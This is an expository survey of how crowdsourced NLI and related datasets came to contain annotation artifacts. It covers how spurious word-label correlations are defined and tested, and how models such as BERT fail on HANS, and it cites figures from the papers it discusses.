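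Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. A model trained on questions from the third of writers with the most signs of low effort scored 83.4% on everyone else's questions, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen writers. Testing on unfamiliar writers did not by itself cause a measurable loss. Accuracy averaged 87.5% over seven comparisons, whether or not the training and test questions came from the same people.

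### The samples in the instructions

Researchers usually show workers a few sample items, which the workers may imitate. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call the result instruction bias. They examined 14 datasets, mostly for question answering and none for NLI. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's samples appeared in 72.7% of those samples and about 60% of the items workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, 36% of the samples and 57% of the training questions asked for a name with a phrase such as "What is the name".

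These averages probably exaggerate how much workers copied. In four of the datasets the pattern is *what* followed by a verb such as *is* or *did*, which is how many English questions begin anyway. The researchers may also have chosen samples typical of the questions they wanted.

A small experiment separates these possibilities better. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. With samples, 68% of their questions about the duration of events used *how long*, compared with 38% without. Similarly, 32% of their Quoref-style questions asked for a name with samples, compared with 8% without. The samples clearly mattered, but the task itself also seems to lead people to *how long*, since they used it in more than a third of the duration questions they wrote without samples.

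The students were not crowd workers, but an earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk found a similar effect. In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) paid workers five cents for each rewording of a sentence. They measured variety with a score that is higher when a rewording shares fewer word sequences with the original. The average was 68 when workers saw sample rewordings that changed both words and grammar, 55 when the samples changed words alone, and 63 when there were no samples.

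Instruction bias does not always reveal the answer. A question that begins "What is the name", for example, contains no clue to the name. But the pattern narrows the dataset, so a model may learn to handle only one kind of question. Parmar and colleagues tested this by training models either on items with the dominant pattern or on all items. The table gives average F1 scores (0 to 100) for two sizes of the language model T5 on the six datasets where they tested both.

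| Training items | Model | Test items with the pattern | Test items without it | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pattern only | smaller | 52.6 | 44.0 | 16% |
| pattern only | larger | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8% |
| all | smaller | 53.2 | 48.0 | 10% |
| all | larger | 54.8 | 53.4 | 3% |

The paper's own figures for pattern-only training are 24.5% for smaller models and 8.3% for larger ones. Only the first figure includes DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic, because there was no larger model for it. After training only on DROP questions with patterns such as "How many yards", a model scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. Training on all the questions raised the score on the rest to 78.9, so they were unfamiliar rather than harder.

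Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction patterns. That holds for T5, but not clearly for BART, the other model they tested in two sizes. When they trained BART on all items, the drop was 10.5% for the smaller version and 10.4% for the larger one.

In SNLI, the samples could skew the data more because each one illustrated a label. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers took *animals* and *outdoors* from the sample entailment. The only evidence is the close match in wording. But the samples cannot explain why negation signals contradiction, because the sample contradiction contained no negative word.

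### Writing a right sentence and a wrong one

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) studied a dataset in which the same person wrote both the right and the wrong answer. In the story cloze task, a model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. Crowd workers had read the same four sentences and written a right ending and a wrong one, each of which had to be sensible when read alone. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work. In the right ending, she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one, he is happy about being rejected.

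The dataset's creators had each worker write both endings so that differences in style between people could not reveal the answer. Nine simple methods they tried scored close to chance.

Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the endings without the stories, using only their length and short sequences of words and letters. It classified 64.5% of individual endings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing between a story's two endings, it was right in 72.4% of cases, only 2.3 points below the best system at the time. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, began with a name more often and contained more negative words such as *hates*. Right endings had more adjectives and used *and* more often.

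The classifier could also distinguish the right endings from the stories' original last sentences, with 68.5% accuracy. Both kinds complete the story sensibly, but the people who wrote the right endings were finishing someone else's story instead of their own. Even this difference in the assignment affected how people wrote.

For NLI, the best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the assignment but kept largely the same writers. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) employed 19 professional annotators and gave them regular feedback to discourage systematic patterns. When the annotators wrote hypotheses from scratch, as MNLI's workers had done, 231 of the 255 uses of *never* were in contradictions. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 57.9%, about the same as on an equally large sample of MNLI.

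When the annotators instead edited a copy of the premise, the score fell to 40.4% and the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since many annotators worked on several versions of the task and had received more feedback by the later ones. But feedback had not prevented this link when they wrote from scratch.

The habit also appears in Chinese. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *OCNLI*, gave a task closely based on MNLI's to 145 students of Chinese and other languages at Chinese universities. They made sure that nobody wrote an excessive share of the roughly 56,000 pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier still scored about 65%, compared with 38% for always choosing the most common label. The Chinese word for *any*, which often accompanies negation, appeared 472 times, 439 of them in contradictions.

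### Why quick formulas pay

Suppose a worker has to contradict a caption about a man playing a guitar in the street. *The man is holding a violin* takes some thought, because he might have a violin as well. *Nobody is playing music* is safe and takes no thought. *The man is sleeping* is almost as safe and will contradict the next caption too. Checkers will accept these formulas, and each pays as much as an original sentence. A worker who needs 20 seconds per sentence instead of 60 earns three times as much per hour.

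The formulas for the other two labels, such as deleting words for entailment and adding a detail for neutral, are just as quick to use. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted such formulas to write "quickly and efficiently". Poliak and colleagues add that nothing in the procedure encouraged less obvious sentences. They also point out that different people often give the same answers when asked in psychological studies to list the properties of familiar things. People may therefore write the same sentences even when they gain nothing by working quickly.

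The evidence that pay matters is weaker than the evidence that the assignment does. Jiang and colleagues offered some workers an extra five cents for each rewording that nobody else had written, which doubled the payment. These workers' variety score averaged 69, compared with 66 for workers offered no bonus. Hu and colleagues promised a bonus for varied hypotheses and for contradictions without negation, but 198 of 212 uses of the word *any* were still in contradictions.

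Hu and colleagues had more success with a strict rule. They allowed negation in only one of every three contradictions and cut the pay of writers who broke the rule. Negative words disappeared from the strongest clues, but the word *only* replaced them, and 179 of its 216 uses were in contradictions. None of these experiments compared payment per item with an hourly wage, so the difficulty of inventing a false sentence on demand may matter more than the pay.

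### Which cause fits which clue

The task itself best explains the clues that recur across datasets. Negation is a clue to contradiction in SNLI, MNLI, the professionals' data and the Chinese data. The task probably also explains why *at least* signals entailment about nine times out of ten in both SNLI and the Chinese data, since the phrase is a safe way to turn an exact number into a weaker claim.

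SNLI's *animals* and *outdoors* fit the sample sentences better, although photographs of dogs in fields would have encouraged these words anyway. Purpose clauses could have come from the sample neutral hypothesis, which contained one, or from the ease of inventing a reason. Workers' personal habits explain the poor results on OpenBookQA questions by writers absent from the training data, but they explain little of what is known about MNLI.

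### Why more writers do not remove a shared habit

Hiring more people dilutes personal habits, but not a habit that they all share. Suppose writer *i* uses *not* more often in contradictions than in other hypotheses, by an amount b + eᵢ. Here b is the part common to all writers, and eᵢ is the writer's personal deviation, which averages zero over the population. If n people write equal amounts, the dataset's average surplus is:

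b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The second term typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so having a hundred times as many writers makes it about ten times smaller. The first term stays the same. In the earlier example, 83% of the hypotheses with *not* were contradictions, and that share would be the same whether ten or ten thousand people with this habit wrote them.

Adding writers also dilutes personal habits more slowly when a few people do most of the work. OpenBookQA's five busiest writers contributed so much that its 84 writers dilute personal habits only about as well as 13 equally busy writers would. More writers, or a more even division of the work, could help with OpenBookQA, but would do little about the negation clue in NLI, which persisted when trained professionals and language students replaced anonymous crowd workers.

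Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not guarantee a dataset free of these clues either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's writing task to three language models. Classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly.

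## When does a correlation between a word and a label count as spurious?

One definition of a spurious correlation is a correlation that is not part of the task. This works well for *cat*, since nobody thinks that mentioning a cat should make a sentence false. It is less helpful for *not*, which changes what a sentence means, or for *amazing* in a film review, which most readers would take to mean that the reviewer liked the film.

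Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, for example because a third factor produces both variables. Few machine-learning researchers use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, the papers objected to a correlation for one or more of these reasons:

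| Objection to the correlation | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| A person doing the task would not use it | 53 (18%) |

A correlation can fail one of these standards and pass another. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate although neither causes the other. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could use moonlight to predict the tides reasonably well.

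### Competency problems

The strictest proposal for language data comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They count every correlation between a single simple feature and the label as spurious. A simple feature is usually the presence of one word. They call a task a **competency problem** if no such feature carries any information about the label. In symbols, for every feature xᵢ and every label y:

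p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

If NLI met this condition, a third of the hypotheses containing *not* would be entailments, a third neutral and a third contradictions. The same would be true of *sleeping*, *tall* and every other word. A model could then find the label only by working out how the words combine.

Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word *amazing*. Most film reviews that contain it are favourable, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. A competent speaker understands all these uses and does not judge a review by that one word. They therefore argue that the correlation reflects how often reviewers choose certain phrases, not how language expresses an opinion.

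They accept that a system for sorting real reviews should use the correlation, but they want to exclude it when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. Their condition thus describes an ideal dataset, and no ordinary collection of text is likely to meet it. They present the condition as a reasonable assumption, not something they can prove, and admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

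### How a slight preference skews a dataset

Gardner and colleagues then ask what happens when people with biases try to create such a dataset. Their model has two labels, positive and negative, and an ideal pool of examples in which every word appears equally often with each. A writer draws an example from the pool. If it contains a particular word and has the negative label, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. The writer keeps everything else. The model approximates the result of many kinds of bias, though people do not literally work like this.

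Suppose the writer draws 2,000 examples that contain the word, 1,000 with each label. All 1,000 positive examples survive, along with 1,000 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive examples among the survivors is therefore:

p(positive | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Drawing replacements does not change this share, because the replacements come from the same pool and the writer treats them the same way. The share is one half with no bias (r = 0), 1/1.8 (56%) if the writer rejects a fifth of the negative examples, and 100% if the writer rejects all of them. It does not depend on how common the word is.

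In a real dataset with n examples containing the word, the observed share will differ a little from p = 1/(2 − r) by chance. Its variance is:

p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n)

The formula in the paper squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², apparently by mistake. This does not affect the argument, because the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n either way. Collecting more examples from the same process brings the observed share closer to p but does not change p, so it makes a bias easier to detect without reducing it.

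### A statistical test for biased words

To separate bias from chance, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions. Here p̂ is the observed share of a word's uses that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The numerator is the excess over the expected share, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation for a word that occurs n times.

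SNLI contains about 28,000 different words. If none of them were biased, a test at the 0.01 level would still flag about 280. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.01 by the number of words tested. This raises the threshold for z to about 4.96.

With such a strict threshold, the test can miss a weak bias until the word appears in many examples. Suppose a writer rejects one in twenty of the negative examples that contain a word, so that r = 0.05. The share of positive examples rises from 0.5 to only 1/1.95, or 0.513. The table gives the expected z for this bias at increasing word frequencies, and the share of positive examples at which the test would flag a word.

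| Occurrences of the word | Expected z if r = 0.05 | Share needed to flag a word |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 52.5% |
| 37,400 | 4.96 | 51.3% |
| 100,000 | 8.1 | 50.8% |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that realistic datasets deviate further from a competency problem as they grow. This is true in that more words cross the threshold, but the bias is the same in every row of the table. They found the same effect in SNLI, where a random sample of about 24% of the training data had far fewer flagged words than the full set.

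A low count of flagged words is therefore weak evidence that a small dataset is clean. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a test set for commonsense knowledge, reports that 83 of 3,852 words were flagged and describes them as harmless because they are infrequent. But the statistical test is least able to detect bias in infrequent words. In SNLI, even a word that always appeared with the same label would have to occur at least 13 times to be flagged.

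The test may be more useful while a dataset is still being built. *Jamp* (2023) built a Japanese NLI dataset about time from templates, running the test along the way and changing the vocabulary and templates that produced correlations. In the end, only one word clearly correlated with a label.

The test also treats each occurrence of a word as an independent draw, which is a weakness when it is applied to crowdsourced text. SNLI's roughly 2,500 workers wrote more than 200 hypotheses each on average. If one worker used a word often and always with the same label, the test could flag that word even if no other worker used it that way.

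### Which words the test flags in SNLI

Unlike pointwise mutual information, z accounts for how often a word occurs, so it ranks *opposing* (z = 3.2), which occurred only five times, far below *nobody* (z ≈ 31).

Gardner and colleagues found many more biased words in SNLI than a ranking by mutual information would suggest. Some are very common words that appear slightly more often with one label. *For* and *to* have the two highest z values for neutral, which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral. *There* has the highest value for entailment, and *near* has the fifth highest.

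In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) calculated z for words in the hypotheses alone. They also included features other than single words, such as the label that a hypothesis-only version of BERT predicts.

| Label | Highest values of z for single words | z for BERT's hypothesis-only prediction |
|---|---|---|
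| entailment | *outside* 102 | 422 |
| neutral | *his* 57, *friends* 56, *tall* 53 | 436 |
| contradiction | *sleeping* 93, *nobody* 68, *no* 63 | 434 |

*Sleeping* ranks above *nobody* here because it is more common. BERT's prediction has a much higher z than any word, partly because BERT makes a prediction for every hypothesis and partly because it can combine many weak clues.

### Whether models learn the weak correlations

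A word that appears with the positive label 51.3% of the time is almost useless by itself for predicting the label. Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn such correlations anyway by giving two trained models one word at a time. The models were ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the much smaller RTE dataset.

They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z was highest. For each label, they selected the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word twice, once as the whole premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the whole hypothesis with an empty premise. They averaged the probability that the model gave to that label and compared the two groups.

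On SNLI, the average probability was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, it was 2.2 points higher for entailment. Gardner and colleagues think the effect is weaker on RTE because that dataset is about a hundred times smaller. That fits their theory, but the models were also different, and the datasets were made in different ways.

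The SNLI result shows that ALBERT had learned the correlations, but not that it would follow them when a full sentence pair supported a different label. A one-word input has no right answer, so it is sensible to guess from the frequencies in the training data. Gardner and colleagues themselves warn that such unnatural inputs may not show how a model treats the words in context. In Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment, a model usually changed its answer when given a rewritten premise, even though the hypothesis still contained its clues.

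*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a model relies on a suspicious pattern in context. A language model rewords a real pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the tested model's prediction changes.

They tested ten patterns from MNLI, including shared words and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Combining *always* or *every* in the premise with *never* or *no* in the hypothesis multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten, but neither model relied on this pattern. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model does. The method is limited because rewording a pair can change other things about it, and the edits often removed several patterns at once.

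Gardner and colleagues also write that artifacts can produce a high score on a test set with the same correlations but "will necessarily fail" once those correlations are gone. They do not test this prediction, and it is certain only for a rule based on a single word, which would do no better than chance on perfectly balanced data. A model that combines the word with its context might lose much less accuracy, or none.

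They ran no out-of-domain test to measure how much accuracy real models lose. Wu and colleagues later tested models on harder data. When they trained BERT on a version of SNLI expanded with generated examples and filtered using z, its accuracy on SNLI's hard items rose from 80.3% to 82.8%. The gain is consistent with the prediction but small, and the hard items still come from SNLI.

### Correlations that arise without biased writers

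Gardner and colleagues trace the correlations to human bias, in a broad sense that includes habits of word choice. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that words can predict labels under much milder conditions. He shows this with an invented language for restaurant reviews. Every sentence has three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in *the pizza / isn't / delicious*. Only the verb and the adjective determine whether the review is positive.

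In this language, reviewers may prefer pizza to sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is then (1 + α)/2, or 80% if α is 0.6. *Pizza* therefore predicts a positive label, but replacing it with *sushi* in any sentence would not change the label.

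The adjective is a different case. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews with a plain verb and a favourable adjective, such as *is delicious*. The other positive reviews negate an unfavourable adjective, as in *isn't disappointing*. Let β₋ be the share of negative reviews with a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective. The other negative reviews negate a favourable adjective.

Suppose both shares are 0.9, so that people negate one sentence in ten whatever their opinion. If the two labels are equally common, 90% of the reviews with a favourable adjective are positive. The adjective therefore violates the competency condition, although nothing here resembles a bias. For both the verb and the adjective to satisfy the condition, β₊ and β₋ would have to be exactly one half, so reviewers would have to negate half their sentences. A more realistic language would add many more such requirements,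 and Eisenstein concludes that hardly any real data could meet them all.

The reverse can also happen. With β₊ and β₋ both at 0.9, the verb alone reveals nothing about the label, yet changing *is* to *isn't* reverses it. Whether a word predicts a label and whether changing the word would change the label are therefore separate matters:

| | Changing the word leaves the label alone | Changing the word can change the label |
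|---|---|---|
| **The word alone predicts the label** | *pizza*, if reviewers prefer it | *delicious*, if negation is rare |
| **The word alone predicts nothing** | *pizza*, if reviewers have no preference | *isn't*, if both kinds of review negate equally often |

Eisenstein recommends focusing on the top left cell. Its correlations are the least likely to hold in a new setting, because tastes and topics vary from place to place while word meanings are fairly stable. For example, other diners may prefer sushi, but they will still use *delicious* as praise.

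*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced counterfactual invariance, the idea that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change the prediction. The paper informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Eisenstein agrees that such a judgment is unavoidable. Counts of words and labels cannot distinguish *pizza* from *delicious*, so someone has to know what the words mean and what the task is.

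In the invented language, the verb and the adjective both affect the label, so neither criterion gives a reason to be more suspicious of one than the other. Eisenstein concludes that anyone who wants to single out negation, one of the clues that started this research on NLI, needs a further argument.

### Where balancing would have to stop

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept that context can reverse the meaning of any word, but point out that it can do the same to any phrase. They give a training set of four phrases:

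| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| *very good* | positive |
| *very bad* | negative |
| *not good* | negative |
| *not bad* | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the competency condition. A model could still score perfectly by memorising the word pairs. It would then misjudge *not very good*, because it has learned that *very good* is positive. When *good* appears alone, the model could only guess the label.

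Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but in the four phrases, the pairs contain all the information about the label. If every pair appeared equally often with both labels, a model would have nothing left to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would have the same effect on a dataset of longer texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

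Their argument does not refute the competency condition, which applies only to simple features, but it does show that the argument from context gives no reason to stop at single words. Figures from Wu and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice, since BERT's hypothesis-only prediction had a z at least four times as high as that of any single word.

That work is also the closest thing to a reply from one of the original researchers. Wu and colleagues now refer to "task-independent" features, which allow a model to find the label without solving the task, instead of calling every simple correlation spurious. But their list is longer than before and includes every word, every pair of neighbouring words, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise and BERT's prediction. The new term allows for the judgment that Eisenstein asks for, but their method makes little use of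 that judgment.

### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide the features that researchers call spurious into two kinds, using two probabilities from the study of causation:

- The **probability of necessity** concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature with something else that fits.
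- The **probability of sufficiency** concerns examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

The name of a famous director in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency for the sentiment label. Replacing *Spielberg* with another name does not make a positive review negative, and adding the name does not make a review positive, so a model should ignore it when predicting sentiment.

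*Not*, by contrast, can be necessary for the label. One of their premises states that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis *The differential will not grow* contradicts it. Removing *not* removes the contradiction, so even a perfect reader has to take the word into account. It is not sufficient, though, because adding *not* to an arbitrary hypothesis may produce any of the three labels. Shared words between premise and hypothesis are usually necessary for entailment in the same way. *The doctor was paid by the actor* entails *The actor paid the doctor*, but not *The teacher paid the doctor*.

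Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that this makes nearly every word spurious to some degree, much as in a competency problem. But they draw a different conclusion: a model should give the same answer with or without an irrelevant feature, and should learn how a necessary one interacts with the rest of the sentence.

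Their experiments support the distinction. They added two exclamation marks to some MNLI hypotheses as an artificial irrelevant feature, and used shared words as a necessary one. In each case they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa only on examples from one group and tested it on the other. The exclamation marks made little difference. But a model trained on pairs with many shared words did badly on pairs with few, especially on entailments, even though the number of shared words had been useless for predicting the label in training. <br>

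In another experiment, they gradually erased each feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Erasing the exclamation marks did little harm, but erasing the information about shared words greatly reduced accuracy on pairs that had many words in common and no entailment.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because pairs with and without exclamation marks are otherwise alike, while pairs with many and few shared words test different skills, such as recognising synonyms or knowing where Canada is cold. Joshi and colleagues would say this is their point, since nobody can vary a necessary feature of real language and keep everything else the same.

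Ravuru and Srivastava appear to contradict them by calling negation and shared words logically independent of the NLI label, but the two claims are about different changes to the text. Deleting *not* from a sentence changes its meaning, so the label should usually change too. Ravuru and Srivastava instead reword the sentence without a negative word, which keeps its meaning, so the label should stay the same. A model that understands negation would label both versions correctly, but one that treats *not* as a sign of contradiction may mislabel the reworded sentence.

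### Should a model ignore what a word really tells it?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue against balancing a dataset to remove correlations between words and labels, because people leave most of what they mean unsaid and readers have to fill in the most likely context. Asked in 2022 who was the president of the United States, a person would have answered Joe Biden, though the right answer would have been different in a conversation about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing*. Balancing out such associations would deprive a model of sensible defaults, including common-sense assumptions such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

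Suppose 90% of the reviews containing *amazing* are favourable. If the rest of a review is unclear, a model that uses this correlation will be right 90% of the time, while a model that ignores the word will be right half the time. If the rest is clear, both models should be able to classify the review from the context. The correlation does harm only when a model gives it too much weight relative to the context, or is too confident when there is little context.

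Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example of such overconfidence. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews rated the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, although a reader cannot tell whether the surprise was pleasant. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that declines to answer or asks for more information.

There is less reason to let a model use individual words as evidence in NLI than in film reviews. Reviewers use *amazing* because they liked a film, so the correlation exists in the text that people want to classify, but SNLI's workers used *sleeping* because they had been asked for a false sentence. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in claims that a system checks against documents. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that negation does not go with contradiction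 in more naturally produced text, but the two studies it cites examined NLI datasets, so they are weak evidence for this. Some hypotheses are plausible or absurd whatever the premise, which is real evidence about the label, and a model should keep that knowledge.

Sometimes a model should not use a correlation even though it is real and stable. Bell and Wang describe this problem in systems that detect abusive comments. Words such as *gay* do predict abuse, because minority groups are often targets of it online, but a system that relies on these words will also penalise harmless comments by and about gay people. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases for this reason, although they expect balancing to remove them only partly.

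Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the data are balanced, and can make a model more vulnerable to other spurious features. Their proof covers a simple linear model, but they found similar effects in neural networks applied to abusive comments and photographs of faces.

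The two sides disagree more about training sets than about test sets. Gardner and colleagues are sure that a test of understanding needs balanced data, but say only that training "presumably" does too. Schwartz and Stanovsky mainly criticise balanced training data. A test set in which *amazing* appears equally often in good and bad reviews can show whether a model uses the rest of the sentence, even if data balanced this way would be poor for training a system to sort real reviews.

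## What happened when models met sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer?

Researchers have used challenge sets most thoroughly to test whether models treat words shared by the premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. This word overlap is one of the clues that crowd workers left in SNLI.

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, tested InferSent, a neural network trained on SNLI, on comparisons such as *The woman is more cheerful than the man*. They paired each one either with itself or with the reverse, *The man is more cheerful than the woman*, which contradicts it. InferSent scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set but 50.4% on these pairs, because it labelled most of both kinds as entailments. Contradictions make up only 8.5% of the thousand SNLI pairs with the most word overlap.

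In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues extended the idea from comparisons to thirty kinds of sentence with their challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

### The three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues expected models trained on MNLI to learn up to three shortcuts, which they call heuristics, because far more MNLI pairs support each one than contradict it. In the table, the premise comes before the slash and the hypothesis after it.

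| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | *The judge was paid by the actor / The actor paid the judge* | *The actor was paid by the judge / The actor paid the judge* |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | *The artist and the student called the judge / The student called the judge* | *The senator near the lawyer danced / The lawyer danced* |
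| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | *The lawyer knew that the judges shouted / The judges shouted* | *If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist / The actor slept* |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, because a clause is an unbroken run of words, and any such run taken from the premise contains only the premise's words.

### How McCoy and colleagues built HANS

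For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence patterns, or templates, in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it does not. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which gives pairs such as *The lawyer by the actor ran* and *The actor ran*. They generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, so half of the 30,000 pairs are entailments. They also kept the three groups from overlapping, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group, for example, is an unbroken run of words from its premise.

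To rule out another explanation for a model's answers, HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. If it paired *The student read the book* with *The book read the student*, a model could reject the hypothesis simply because books do not read. Many of its sentences are therefore about people, such as doctors, lawyers and senators.

As the other control, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear in MNLI's training set at least 50 times in each construction a template needed. If *believed* always took a noun as its object in the training data, a model could hardly learn that *The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer* does not entail *The doctor believed the lawyer*.

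HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the difference between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, the premise *The actor was helped by the judge* leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, so the hypothesis *The actor helped the judge* could be neutral. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that the actor did not help the judge, so the hypothesis could also be a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues therefore counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as "non-entailment". Merging the two labels before training gave similar results. The scoring rule is lenient, since a model that picked one of the three labels at random would be right on two thirds of the non-entailed pairs.

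### The results in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. BERT was among the best models for the task at the time, and was the only one of the four pretrained on a large body of general text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
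|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Their accuracy was nearly perfect where the heuristics give the right answer and mostly below 10% where the heuristics give the wrong one. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS as a whole, and BERT averaged only about 55% over the six groups.

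BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as *The judge called the lawyer* and *The lawyer called the judge*. It did better on some other kinds of pairs, such as *The actor and the doctor saw the artist* and *The actor saw the doctor*, where it scored 39%. When the premise was a sentence like *If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced*, BERT correctly rejected the "if" clause (*The doctor resigned*) about half the time but never rejected the main clause (*The lawyer danced*).

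Lexical overlap alone would produce the wrong answer in all three groups, so these results do not show that the models had learned three separate heuristics. It is also the only one of the three that DAM could have used. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any unfamiliar kind of sentence would score the same as one that relied on shared words.

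### How people did on the same sentences

Some HANS sentences are awkward, so the models might have failed because the test is too hard. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of 2,280 pairs to workers on Mechanical Turk. They discarded the answers of 105 people who got at least one of ten very easy control questions wrong. The remaining 95 scored 76%, compared with 92% for crowd workers on MNLI in another study. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97% on a smaller sample.

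People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors follow a different pattern from BERT's. Crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. Difficulty alone would not explain BERT's result, because a confused reader should make mistakes on both kinds of pair.

People may have found some kinds of pair harder than others, even though the average was balanced. Some of the templates come from psychology experiments with sentences that mislead human readers. In one experiment, participants read *As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic*, and some then said that Jerry had played the violin.

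### Retraining on sentences like those in HANS

A model may fail a challenge set because its training data lacked similar examples or because it cannot learn the skill. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed distinguishing these causes by training the model a little more on examples from the challenge set. If the model soon does well on both the challenge set and the original test, the problem was probably the original training data. If it does not improve on the challenge set, the problem is probably the model itself.

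*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu et al., 2019) tested whether models improved after further training on a few examples from challenge sets made by altering MNLI sentence pairs. In one set, every hypothesis ended with the words *and true is true*, which reduce its word overlap with the premise without changing its meaning. Training the ESIM model on a hundred of these examples recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost. Training on misspelled sentences hardly helped.

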